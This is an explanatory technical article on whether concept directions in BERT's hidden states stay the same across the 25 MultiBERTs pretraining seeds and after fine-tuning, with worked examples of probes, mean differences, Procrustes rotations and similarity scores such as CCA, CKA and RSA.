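# Stability of BERT concept directions across pretraining seeds and fine-tuning

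## BERT, its hidden states and the 25 MultiBERTs copies

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns each word of a passage into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and a small extra layer can use those numbers to classify the passage or to find the answer to a question in it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, often report that a concept such as grammatical number or gender corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Most of these reports rest on the one trained model that Google published. But training involves chance, so a second run of the same procedure produces a different model, and further training on a task also changes the model. Whether a concept's direction survives these changes depends partly on what counts as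 the same direction.

### What BERT computes

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds vectors that mark the token's position and text segment. Each layer then recomputes all the vectors, using self-attention to combine information from every position, left and right, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

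A hidden state is the vector of 768 numbers for one token at one layer. A sentence of ten tokens has 120 hidden states across the 12 layers, not counting the vectors that enter the first layer.

Every input begins with a token called CLS, for "classification", which doesn't represent a word. Sentence classifiers usually use its hidden state at the last layer as a summary of the whole input. Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned.

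BERT's first round of training, called pretraining, needs only raw text. It picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from their context. A mask token replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, a random word replaces 10%, and the other 10% stay unchanged. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy". When "hairy" is chosen, the model usually receives a mask in its place and occasionally receives "my dog is apple", but the correct output is always "hairy". The text has no labels for plurals, but a masked "is" or "are" is hard to predict without some record of whether the subject is singular or plural. In a second, simultaneous task, the model predicts whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. The text came from BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion), and training took a million steps on 256 sequences each.

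### How to obtain a concept direction

A concept direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in hidden-state space along which a named concept varies. There are two common ways to find one, and both start from hidden states that a researcher has labelled as having the concept or lacking it. Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, and that four words gave these:

| Word | Grammatical number | Hidden state |
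|---|---|---|
| dog | singular | (1, 1) |
| car | singular | (5, 1) |
| dogs | plural | (3, 3) |
| cars | plural | (7, 3) |

The mean-difference direction is the average plural state, (5, 3), minus the average singular state, (3, 1). This gives (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1.

The readout direction comes from a linear classifier, also called a probe. A probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Here the second number is enough to separate the groups, since it is 1 for both singulars and 3 for both plurals, while the first number also varies between dogs and cars. The probe that separates singulars from plurals by the widest margin has the weights (0, 1), and that vector is the readout direction.

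The two directions lie 45 degrees apart and have different uses. The mean difference fails as a detector because "car" and "dogs" score equally along it, but adding it, (2, 2), to the state for "car" gives exactly the state for "cars". Moving the state for "car" along the readout direction instead takes it to (5, 3), which is not the state of any of the words.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the general form. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average states with and without the concept, the mean difference is μ₁ − μ₀. The direction that best separates the groups is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where the matrix Σ describes how widely the states spread within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction away from dimensions in which states in the same group vary a lot. In three recent language models, they found that the direction that best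 detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed the model's output, and that the latter was closer to the mean difference.

A probe's weights and the mean difference can point much more than 45 degrees apart. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights of 150 probes with a vector nearly identical to the mean difference, and reports median cosines of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. When each probe was trained five times on different portions of the data, the two least similar versions of the weights had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99 for the mean difference. These models are larger than BERT and of a different type, so the figures may not carry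 over, but the same caution applies. A readout direction can shift when only the examples change, so a mismatch between two trained models is hard to interpret without knowing how much the direction shifts within a single model.

In one respect, the two methods succeed or fail together. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the average states with and without a concept are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any of the usual (convex) measures of error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also states the converse, that some linear classifier beats a constant guess whenever the averages differ.

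Researchers have used both methods on BERT. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained a probe to tell singular from plural subjects and scaled its weight vector to unit length. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020) subtracts the vector of a mild adjective from that of an extreme one, which removes their shared meaning and leaves intensity. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) averages these differences (e.g. "awesome" minus "good") over many adjective scales.

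The choice of tokens that supply the hidden states also matters. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) reports that BERT relies on rather distinct encodings of number for nouns and verbs, so a description of "BERT's number direction" needs to specify the kind of word and the layer.

Both methods require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without named concepts, to rebuild each hidden state from a few features in a large learned dictionary. People interpret the features afterwards.

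### What a pretraining seed fixes, and what fine-tuning changes

The pretraining seed is the number that determines a model's random initial weights and the random order of its training text. From here on, "copies" means BERT models pretrained with the same procedure but different seeds.

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a labelled task. Devlin and colleagues add one output layer and train it together with all the pretrained weights. The process is short. Three passes through MNLI, a set of 392,000 sentence pairs labelled for whether the second sentence follows from the first, take about 37,000 steps at their batch size of 32. Three passes through RTE, a similar task with 2,500 examples, take fewer than 240. The learning rate is also lower, between a fifth and a half of its peak in pretraining.

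Fine-tuning randomizes the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new layer, but the model's other weights start from those of the original model. An old direction can therefore persist if these weights change little. Two MultiBERTs copies have no common starting point, so their directions can't match for this reason.

### The MultiBERTs

Pretraining several copies of BERT to compare them is expensive. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) removed that obstacle by releasing 25 BERT-base models, each pretrained from a different seed. Each run lasted two million steps of 256 sequences and took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The stated purpose was to distinguish properties of one particular trained model from properties of the training procedure. The release also included the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for experiments on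 several seeds, and a case study of gender bias.

Sellam and colleagues published 28 intermediate snapshots for each of five runs, 140 in all. They saved one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that. The set includes the untrained starting weights, which have a *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint* page for step 0. Müller-Eberstein, at the IT University of Copenhagen, later added 31 early snapshots for each of the same five seeds, under the name EarlyBERTs.

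The MultiBERTs' training differed from the original BERT's in a few ways. They trained for twice as many steps and used sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas the original used 128 tokens for the first 90% of training. Their text also came from BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, but it was collected more recently because the exact original dataset is not available. On most of the standard language tasks that Sellam and colleagues tried, the original BERT scores within the range of the 25 MultiBERTs. On the question-answering set SQuAD 2.0, the MultiBERTs score 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher (95% interval), and according to Google's *MultiBERTs* model card, other differences have probably gone unnoticed. If a direction reported in the original is missing from the MultiBERTs, the changes in training could be the reason, so comparisons among the 25 are cleaner.

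How similarly the copies behave depends on the test. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each copy five times on MNLI and counted how often pairs of the fine-tuned models gave the same answer. Pairs from the same pretraining seed agreed on 93.6% of items, and pairs from different seeds on 90.1%. They also tested the models on HANS, a challenge set designed to catch reliance on shallow cues. On the HANS items where those cues mislead, agreement was 88.3% within a seed and 81.9% across seeds, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points with the pretraining seed. This suggests that copies that give similar answers on ordinary test items can differ in how they reach them, which is one reason not to assume that their hidden states are organised alike.

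Each MultiBERTs seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so the 25 models can't show which of the two changed a direction. Separating them would require a crossed design, in which each of several sets of initial weights is trained with each of several data orders. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) used this design with ten runs of a small six-layer model trained on synthetic statements about cities, and measured how well each run generalised after fine-tuning. A run's score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights, so a good result depended on the combination. If BERT behaves similarly, there may be no simple answer to which factor is responsible, though a small model trained on synthetic data is weak evidence about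 BERT.

Later releases have not settled how much initial weights and data order each matter in larger models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word, but its main runs also vary both factors together. Some extra runs at the 160-million-weight size were supposed to vary one factor at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them and concluded that data order may matter somewhat more than initial weights. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the earliest snapshots and found that the runs meant to differ only in initial weights had the same initial weights and data order as the standard model, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of changing initial weights.

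### Three senses in which a direction can recur

Changing both factors together is not a problem if we only want to know whether a direction recurs at all. But "recurs" can mean three things.

- A coordinate match means that the direction has nearly the same 768 numbers in both models. In the two-number example, the readout direction would be close to (0, 1) in the second copy as well, and the first copy's probe would work there unchanged.
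- An aligned match means that the direction agrees only after an alignment map, a function fitted to carry one copy's hidden states onto the other's for the same inputs. If the second copy's states were the first copy's turned by a quarter circle, its readout direction would be (−1, 0), and turning it back would recover (0, 1).
- A refitted match means that fitting the direction afresh in each model finds the concept and gives the same effect on behaviour. Hao and Linzen repeated their experiment on the MultiBERTs and again found that pushing hidden states across the singular–plural divide upset the choice between "is" and "are".

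A refitted match is the weakest requirement, because it leaves open how the new direction lies relative to everything else in the model. The strictness of an aligned match depends on which maps are allowed. The strictest map in common use is the Procrustes rotation, the best-fitting map that only rotates or reflects the space. Sadeghi and Becker needed a more flexible linear map because their three models have hidden states of different sizes. They fitted it on neutral text without concept labels, and the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes.

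A concept direction is global if it keeps its meaning for all kinds of input text within one model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes global directions from those that are meaningful only within one dataset. A universal feature is one that recurs in independently trained models, whether or not it holds for every kind of text.

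## Why the same concept can have different coordinates in two copies

BERT can compute the same outputs with the 768 numbers in its hidden states arranged in any order, so two copies need not use the same order. Suppose we swap the 17th and 203rd coordinates of every hidden state in a trained BERT. To keep the model working, we make the same swap in the vectors that enter the first layer and in all the weights that read from or write to a hidden state. The edited model gives exactly the same outputs, but a concept direction that relied on the 17th coordinate now relies on the 203rd, and a probe trained on the original model may fail on the edited one.

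### Which changes of coordinates leave the outputs unchanged

Each BERT layer has two sublayers, self-attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. A residual connection adds the sublayer's input to its output, and LayerNorm then rescales the sum. Verma and Elbayad (2024) point out in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* that this addition makes sense only if both vectors list their coordinates in the same order. Any reordering (permutation) of the 768 coordinates must therefore be the same in every layer. That still leaves 768! possible orderings, a number with nearly 1,900 digits.

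In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) randomly reordered the coordinates of the original BERT-base, and its output scores changed by at most 0.00002, which is rounding error. Flipping the sign of every coordinate also preserves the output scores if the weights change to match, so a direction and its exact counterpart could have a cosine of −1. Flipping only some of the signs does change the scores, by as much as 106 in GPT-2, which also uses LayerNorm.

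A rotation mixes coordinates instead of reordering them. The next weight matrix can undo any rotation of its input, but whether the whole model's output stays unchanged also depends on the normalisation step. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers. This quantity depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. *QuaRot* (2024) expresses the symmetry as RMSNorm(X) = RMSNorm(XQᵀ)Q for any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one that only rotates or reflects.

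LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers from each of them. In two dimensions, it turns (5, 1) into (2, −2) and then scales this to (1, −1). If we rotate that result by a quarter turn anticlockwise, we get (1, 1). If we rotate first, (5, 1) becomes (−1, 5), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1). The order of the two steps matters, so this rotation is not a symmetry. If we swap the two coordinates instead of rotating, the order doesn't matter. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the general case using the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), which subtracting the mean treats differently from all others.

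There is a way around this for some models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) splits LayerNorm into simpler parts. Up to a constant, the formula is

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(xM) diag(α) + β,

where M subtracts the mean, α holds a learned gain for each coordinate and β holds learned offsets. *SliceGPT* (2024) moves M into the weight matrices before the normalisation and the gains into those after it, which leaves a plain RMSNorm. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses the same conversion to derive a free rotation for "pre-norm" models, which normalise a sublayer's input and leave the running sum alone.

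BERT normalises after the residual addition, so its update is x_new = LayerNorm(x + F(x)), where F is the sublayer. The result, including LayerNorm's gains, enters the next sublayer, and the next residual connection also carries it forward unchanged. The next sublayer's weights could absorb the gains, but the residual connection has no weights to absorb them. A rotation would therefore have to pass through the gains themselves, and stretching coordinates by unequal amounts before a rotation is not the same as stretching them afterwards. Sweeney proves that RMSNorm models whose gains all differ, and stay in place, allow only reorderings and sign flips. The same obstacle applies to BERT, and subtracting the mean also rules out flipping only some signs. Unless some gains are equal, BERT's exact symmetries of this kind are the reorderings and the flip of all signs.

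A symmetry explains why two copies need not share coordinates, but it doesn't imply that a reordering connects them, since the copies compute different functions. For each pair among MultiBERTs seeds 1 to 5, Verma and Elbayad looked for the best reordering by matching coordinates whose values rise and fall together on the same text. They applied it to one model's weights, blended the two models in varying proportions, and measured how far the prediction loss rose above the average of the two originals. If the copies had differed only by a reordering of the hidden coordinates, the correct reordering would have brought this rise to zero. The rise was 7.3 with the best fitted reordering and 5.0 with none. Blending weights is an indirect test of whether hidden states correspond, but the result gives no evidence that reordering accounts for the differences between copies.

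### What cosine to expect by chance

If two copies place a concept in unrelated directions, the cosine between those directions should look like that of two random unit vectors. If we rotate the space so that the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/768. The cosine has mean 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√768, or about 0.036. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07.

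By this baseline, a cosine of 0.2 between two copies is far from chance, even though the angle is 78 degrees. But the baseline assumes every direction is equally likely. If hidden states vary mostly within ten dimensions, directions fitted to them may lie mostly in those ten, where the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.32. A safer baseline repeats the fitting with shuffled labels, so that the directions reflect the shape of the data but not the concept.

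### Fitting a Procrustes rotation

Although rotation is not an exact symmetry of BERT, it may still be a good approximate map between copies. To find the best one, we run the same text through both copies and subtract each copy's average hidden state. Let X and Y hold the results, with one row per token. We want the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ||XR − Y||², the sum of squared differences. Expanding it gives

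||XR − Y||² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, because rotating X does not change its size. So the task is to make tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of XᵀY is USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, s₂ and so on. The trace then equals tr(ZS) = s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives R = UVᵀ.

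The four words from the earlier two-number example can illustrate this. Suppose that the second copy's states are the first copy's after a quarter turn:

| Word | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| car | (5, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| dogs | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| cars | (7, 3) | (−3, 7) |

The mean difference between plural and singular is (2, 2) in the first copy and (−2, 2) in the second. Their cosine is 0, so they look unrelated. After subtracting the averages, XᵀY has rows (−4, 20) and (−4, 4), and its SVD gives an R with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This R takes (2, 2) to (−2, 2), so the cosine after alignment is 1. The fit used only the pairing of words between the copies, not the labels "singular" and "plural".

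In 768 dimensions a rotation has 294,528 free parameters, so it can fit a small set of tokens very well by chance. A fair test uses text that was left out of the fitting. Sweeney ran such a test on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two separately pretrained language models, and measured explained variance (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). The best reordering scored −0.74, the best rotation 0.15 and a general linear map 0.47. These models come from different generations, so two MultiBERTs copies may well match more closely. Still, the difference between 0.15 and 0.47 shows that a rotation can miss much of what a linear map captures.

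Two models can also have a low overall alignment score but align well in the directions where their states vary most. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits rotations between models trained on different languages. At layer 8, the leftover error was 79–93% as large as the target states, but 93% of it lay outside the ten directions in which those states varied most. On a retrieval test, neither a more general linear map nor a small nonlinear network improved on the rotation. However, a concept that accounts for little of the variation may lie in the poorly aligned directions.

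### Probes and mean differences follow different rules

A general linear map transforms the two kinds of concept direction differently. Suppose a hidden state x, written as a row, becomes y = xA in the second copy. A mean difference v is a difference between hidden states, so it transforms as they do and, written as a column, becomes Aᵀv.

The new readout direction w′ must give the same scores as the original direction w, so yw′ = xw for every x. Substituting xA for y gives Aw′ = w, so w′ = A⁻¹w.

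For example, suppose A doubles the first coordinate. A mean difference of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a readout direction of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because the weight on a doubled number must halve to keep the score the same. The cosine between the two results is 0.8. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 10 instead, the cosine drops to 0.2.

The two rules agree for every direction only when A is orthogonal (Aᵀ = A⁻¹), apart from uniform scaling, which changes only the lengths. A Procrustes rotation is orthogonal, so the same rule works for mean differences and probe weights. With a more flexible map, a researcher who transforms probe weights as if they were a mean difference could find a mismatch created by the map.

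The formula for the best separating direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), follows the readout rule, because the spread matrix Σ becomes AᵀΣA and the new direction is A⁻¹Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Many probes are also trained with a penalty on large weights. Stretching the space changes which weights are large, so these probes follow the rule exactly for rotations but only roughly for other maps.

### Outlier coordinates count against free rotation

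A few individual coordinates have a special role in BERT, which they would not have if the model treated all directions alike. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied coordinates where LayerNorm's learned parameters are unusually large across many layers. The original BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the model scores 84.5%. Setting LayerNorm's gain and offset to zero at both coordinates in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but lowers the score to 58.4%. Doing the same to two random coordinates has no effect.

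MultiBERTs seed 1 also has two outliers, but at coordinates 218 and 674. Puccetti and colleagues found the same two throughout that run's snapshots, and removing coordinate 218 clearly hurt accuracy from about step 80,000 onwards. So the positions were stable within a run but differed between two separately trained models. We would expect this if coordinates were interchangeable at the start and training then gave a few of them a special role. However, this comparison includes only one MultiBERTs seed, and the original BERT was trained somewhat differently.

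LayerNorm's gains make this possible because each gain acts on a single coordinate. The optimiser may also contribute. BERT's training used Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's past gradients. Sweeney shows that for AdamW, a variant of Adam, reordering coordinates or flipping their signs preserves the optimiser's record of past gradients, but other rotations generally do not.

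Outlier coordinates can also distort comparisons. In the original BERT, the size of a hidden state at these coordinates correlates with how often the token occurs in the pretraining text. If the plural words in a test set are rarer than the singular ones, the difference between the two means may point partly along an outlier coordinate and so reflect frequency as well as grammatical number. A Procrustes fit is sensitive to outlier coordinates because it minimises squared error, which gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most.

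### A rotation between copies of Pythia

The most ambitious claim about rotation concerns Pythia-70m, a small next-word predictor with 512 numbers in each hidden state. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained copies represent the same things in spaces that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The study compares nine Pythia seeds and several copies of a tiny model trained on bracket sequences.

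McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one Pythia seed and used it to reconstruct the hidden states of the others. Without alignment, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative in the later layers. With one Procrustes rotation per seed pair and layer, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

This is good evidence that the raw coordinates don't match and that a rotation lines up the overall shape of the hidden states, but it is weaker evidence about individual features. On the bracket model, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the states it was trained on. The explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score may not require much more than the right mean and covariance. A more specific test measured whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both copies of Pythia. The average correlation was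 at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which is a large improvement, but many features still behave differently.

The steering results are weaker than the SAE results. McCann built mean-difference directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia seed, and added them unchanged to the hidden states of other seeds. The outputs changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original seed. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures only how much the output probabilities change, not whether they move the opposite way. If the seeds differ by a random rotation, an unaligned vector should be roughly perpendicular to the correct one, so there is no reason to expect a reversal.

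In the bracket model, where the copies shared input and output weights, one steering direction for how deeply the brackets were nested transferred unchanged. McCann expects rotation to repair steering in Pythia too, but this is a prediction listed in the accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and the study does not test it.

### Is the rotation really random?

McCann's main evidence for a uniformly random rotation is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which averages 31.99. A random rotation in d = 512 dimensions should lie about √(2d) = 32 away. But for any orthogonal R,

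||R − I||² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

Each diagonal entry of R is the cosine between a coordinate axis and the direction R sends it to. A distance near 32 therefore means only that these cosines average nearly zero, which is also true of many highly structured maps. For example, if we shift all 512 coordinates by one place, with the last becoming the first, the trace is 0 and the distance is exactly 32.

McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, with those of random rotations, and found no detectable difference. The one-place shift would pass this test too, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle. McCann ruled out a simple reordering, since the nearest one is 29.6 away from R, about as far as for a random matrix. But eigenvalues don't determine which directions R turns into which others. The same shift along a different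 set of perpendicular axes would have the same eigenvalues and would generally be far from any reordering. The tests therefore show that R is far from both the identity and any reordering, but they don't show that it is a uniform draw.

Another of McCann's results fits poorly with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and, without any alignment, paired each dictionary vector with the most similar one from another seed. In Pythia, the cosines of these pairs averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If the spaces differed by a random rotation, even the best match among several thousand vectors would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains the result by saying that the dictionary vectors agree while the encoder, the part of the SAE that detects features, reads from a rotated space, but a rotation of the hidden states should move both the dictionary vectors and the encoder.

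Even two SAEs trained on the same model do not usually agree this well. The research group EleutherAI found that two SAEs trained independently on one layer of Pythia-160m shared only 53% of their features. It used a stricter criterion than McCann, counting a match only when the cosine was above 0.7 for both parts of the SAE. McCann required a cosine above 0.5 on the dictionary vectors alone and found at least 99% matched in the intermediate layers. One possible explanation for the higher agreement is that McCann's SAEs all started from the same random dictionary and many vectors stayed close to their starting points. McCann does not report checking this.

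The distance formula is more informative within a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia seed, R was 16.81 from the identity at layer 3, so the coordinate axes and their images had an average cosine of 0.72. The coordinates had drifted but were still clearly related. McCann advises against relying on this single comparison. Sweeney found that further training left most coordinates in place in several families of newer models. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version trained further on mathematics, 96.2% of coordinates best matched the same coordinate in the other model. Fine-tuning may likewise leave most of BERT's coordinates in place.

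Some of the Pythia results also don't apply to BERT, because Pythia is a pre-norm model. After the conversion described above, rotations that preserve the all-ones direction leave Pythia's function unchanged, but they generally change BERT's. The Procrustes method still works directly, and unaligned probes and SAEs should still be expected to fail. The scores of 0.85 to 0.99 and the claim that the rotations are uniformly random do not carry over. BERT's outlier coordinates offer a sharper test of that claim. If a rotation fitted between two MultiBERTs copies mapped one copy's outlier coordinates to the other's, that rotation would be very unlikely to be a uniform random draw.

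## What similarity scores measure and what they miss

Most comparisons of trained models report a similarity score rather than an alignment map. The score is a single number for how alike two sets of hidden states are on the same inputs. Because it summarizes all 768 dimensions, it can be high even when two copies represent a particular concept quite differently.

Here are four words in two imaginary copies with two-number hidden states:

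| Word | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1.58, 0.5) | (1.58, 0.5) |
| cats | (1.58, −0.5) | (1.58, −0.5) |
| runs | (−1.58, 0.5) | (−1.58, −0.5) |
| run | (−1.58, −0.5) | (−1.58, 0.5) |

The first number separates nouns from verbs in both copies. In copy A, the second number is positive for singular forms ("cat", "runs") and negative for plural ones ("cats", "run"). In copy B, it is negative for words that end in "s". The average singular state and the average plural state in copy B are both (0, 0), so copy B has no direction for grammatical number, and a linear probe for it cannot succeed.

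X and Y hold the two copies' states, arranged as for the Procrustes fit. In this example, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal diag(10, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, so the noun–verb direction has ten times the variance of the other. YᵀX is diag(10, 0), so the copies match exactly along the noun–verb direction and are uncorrelated along the other.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one direction in each copy such that the tokens' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and p is the number of dimensions, then

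mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p.

Some studies average the squares instead. In the example, ρ₁ is 1 and ρ₂ is 0, so both versions give 0.5.

A correlation doesn't depend on how much the states vary along a direction, so CCA gives the small direction as much weight as the large one. Applying any invertible linear map to either copy leaves the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that this is too permissive, because CCA gives the same score to networks that match only in their large directions and networks that match only in their small ones. The paper also proves that when a model has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, any score with this invariance is the same for all full-rank sets of states, which makes it useless. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so a comparison needs many more than 768 tokens.

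Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each copy's states to their main principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most. It usually keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance, then computes the mean CCA of what remains. The noun–verb direction explains about 91% of the variance, so a 99% cut-off keeps both directions and the score is still 0.5. A 90% cut-off would drop the second direction and raise the score to 1.

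Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every correlation but takes a weighted average:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the vector of the tokens' positions along the first copy's i-th CCA direction, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. Directions that contribute more to the first copy's coordinates therefore get larger weights. The weights in the example are √10 and 1, which gives a PWCCA of 0.76. Because of the absolute values, the weights depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the first copy can change PWCCA. Swapping the two copies can also change it.

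### Linear CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a replacement for CCA. Its linear version is

CKA = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY||),

where ||·||² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This amounts to taking the dot product of every pair of tokens within each copy and checking whether the two sets of dot products agree. In the example it is 100/101, or 0.99, which looks nearly perfect even though copy B has lost grammatical number.

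The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. With s₁, s₂ and so on as the singular values of XᵀY, the derivation in the previous section gives

d² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

In the example, d² = 11 + 11 − 20 = 2. The maximum, for copies that share nothing, is 22. Many studies first scale both sets of states to ||X|| = ||Y|| = 1, so d² ranges from 0 to 2 and the example scores 0.18.

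CKA's numerator sums the squares of the same singular values, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. A shared direction with a singular value a tenth as large as another's contributes a tenth as much to the Procrustes formula but only a hundredth as much to CKA.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of tokens within each copy and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

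RSA = Spearman correlation of (distances in X, distances in Y).

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA depends only on these pairwise distances, which rotation preserves. The four words form six pairs. In both copies, the closest pairs are "cat"–"cats" and "runs"–"run", at distance 1. The other four distances are √10 or √11, and the pairs at √10 in one copy are at √11 in the other, so the rank correlation is only 0.5. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the same distances is 0.99, because √10 and √11 are almost equal.

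The table lists the changes that leave each score the same. "Rotation" includes reflection. Adding a constant vector to all of a copy's states changes none of the scores.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the same components survive the cut-off | 0.5 |
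| PWCCA | Uniform scaling; any invertible linear map of the second copy only | 0.76 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.99 |
| Procrustes distance, squared | Rotation; also uniform scaling if both copies are first scaled to the same size | 2 of 22 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranks) | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.5 |

### A score as an average over many readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects these scores to probes. Suppose we assign each token a random target value, fit a linear readout in each copy to predict the targets, and take the dot product of the two readouts' outputs. Averaged over many sets of random targets and normalised, this dot product equals linear CKA if the fitting penalises large weights, or the mean squared CCA if it penalises large outputs instead.

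When we compare copy A with itself, the total agreement is 101 (in units that cancel out of the score), with 100 from the noun–verb direction and 1 from grammatical number. When we compare copy A with copy B, only the 1 from grammatical number is lost, so the score is 100/101, or about 0.99.

The loss lowered the CCA score noticeably because the example has only two dimensions. In BERT-base, losing one of 768 perfectly correlated pairs would lower the mean CCA by only 0.0013. None of the scores in the table would reliably reveal the loss of one low-variance direction in a space that large.

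In real networks, a few directions often dominate. Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights and found that they shared mainly their highest-variance directions. The second-to-last layer had about ten of these, the same as the number of image classes. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares layers within LLaMA 2 chat models and finds that the top three principal components largely determine how CKA changes from layer to layer. BERT's outlier coordinates could influence its similarity scores in the same way.

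### Testing the scores on BERT

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity scores on ten image networks trained from different starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the layer with the highest similarity score in another network was the one at the same depth. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. All the scores did reasonably well on Transformers, the family that includes BERT, so CKA's large advantage on image networks may not carry over to BERT.

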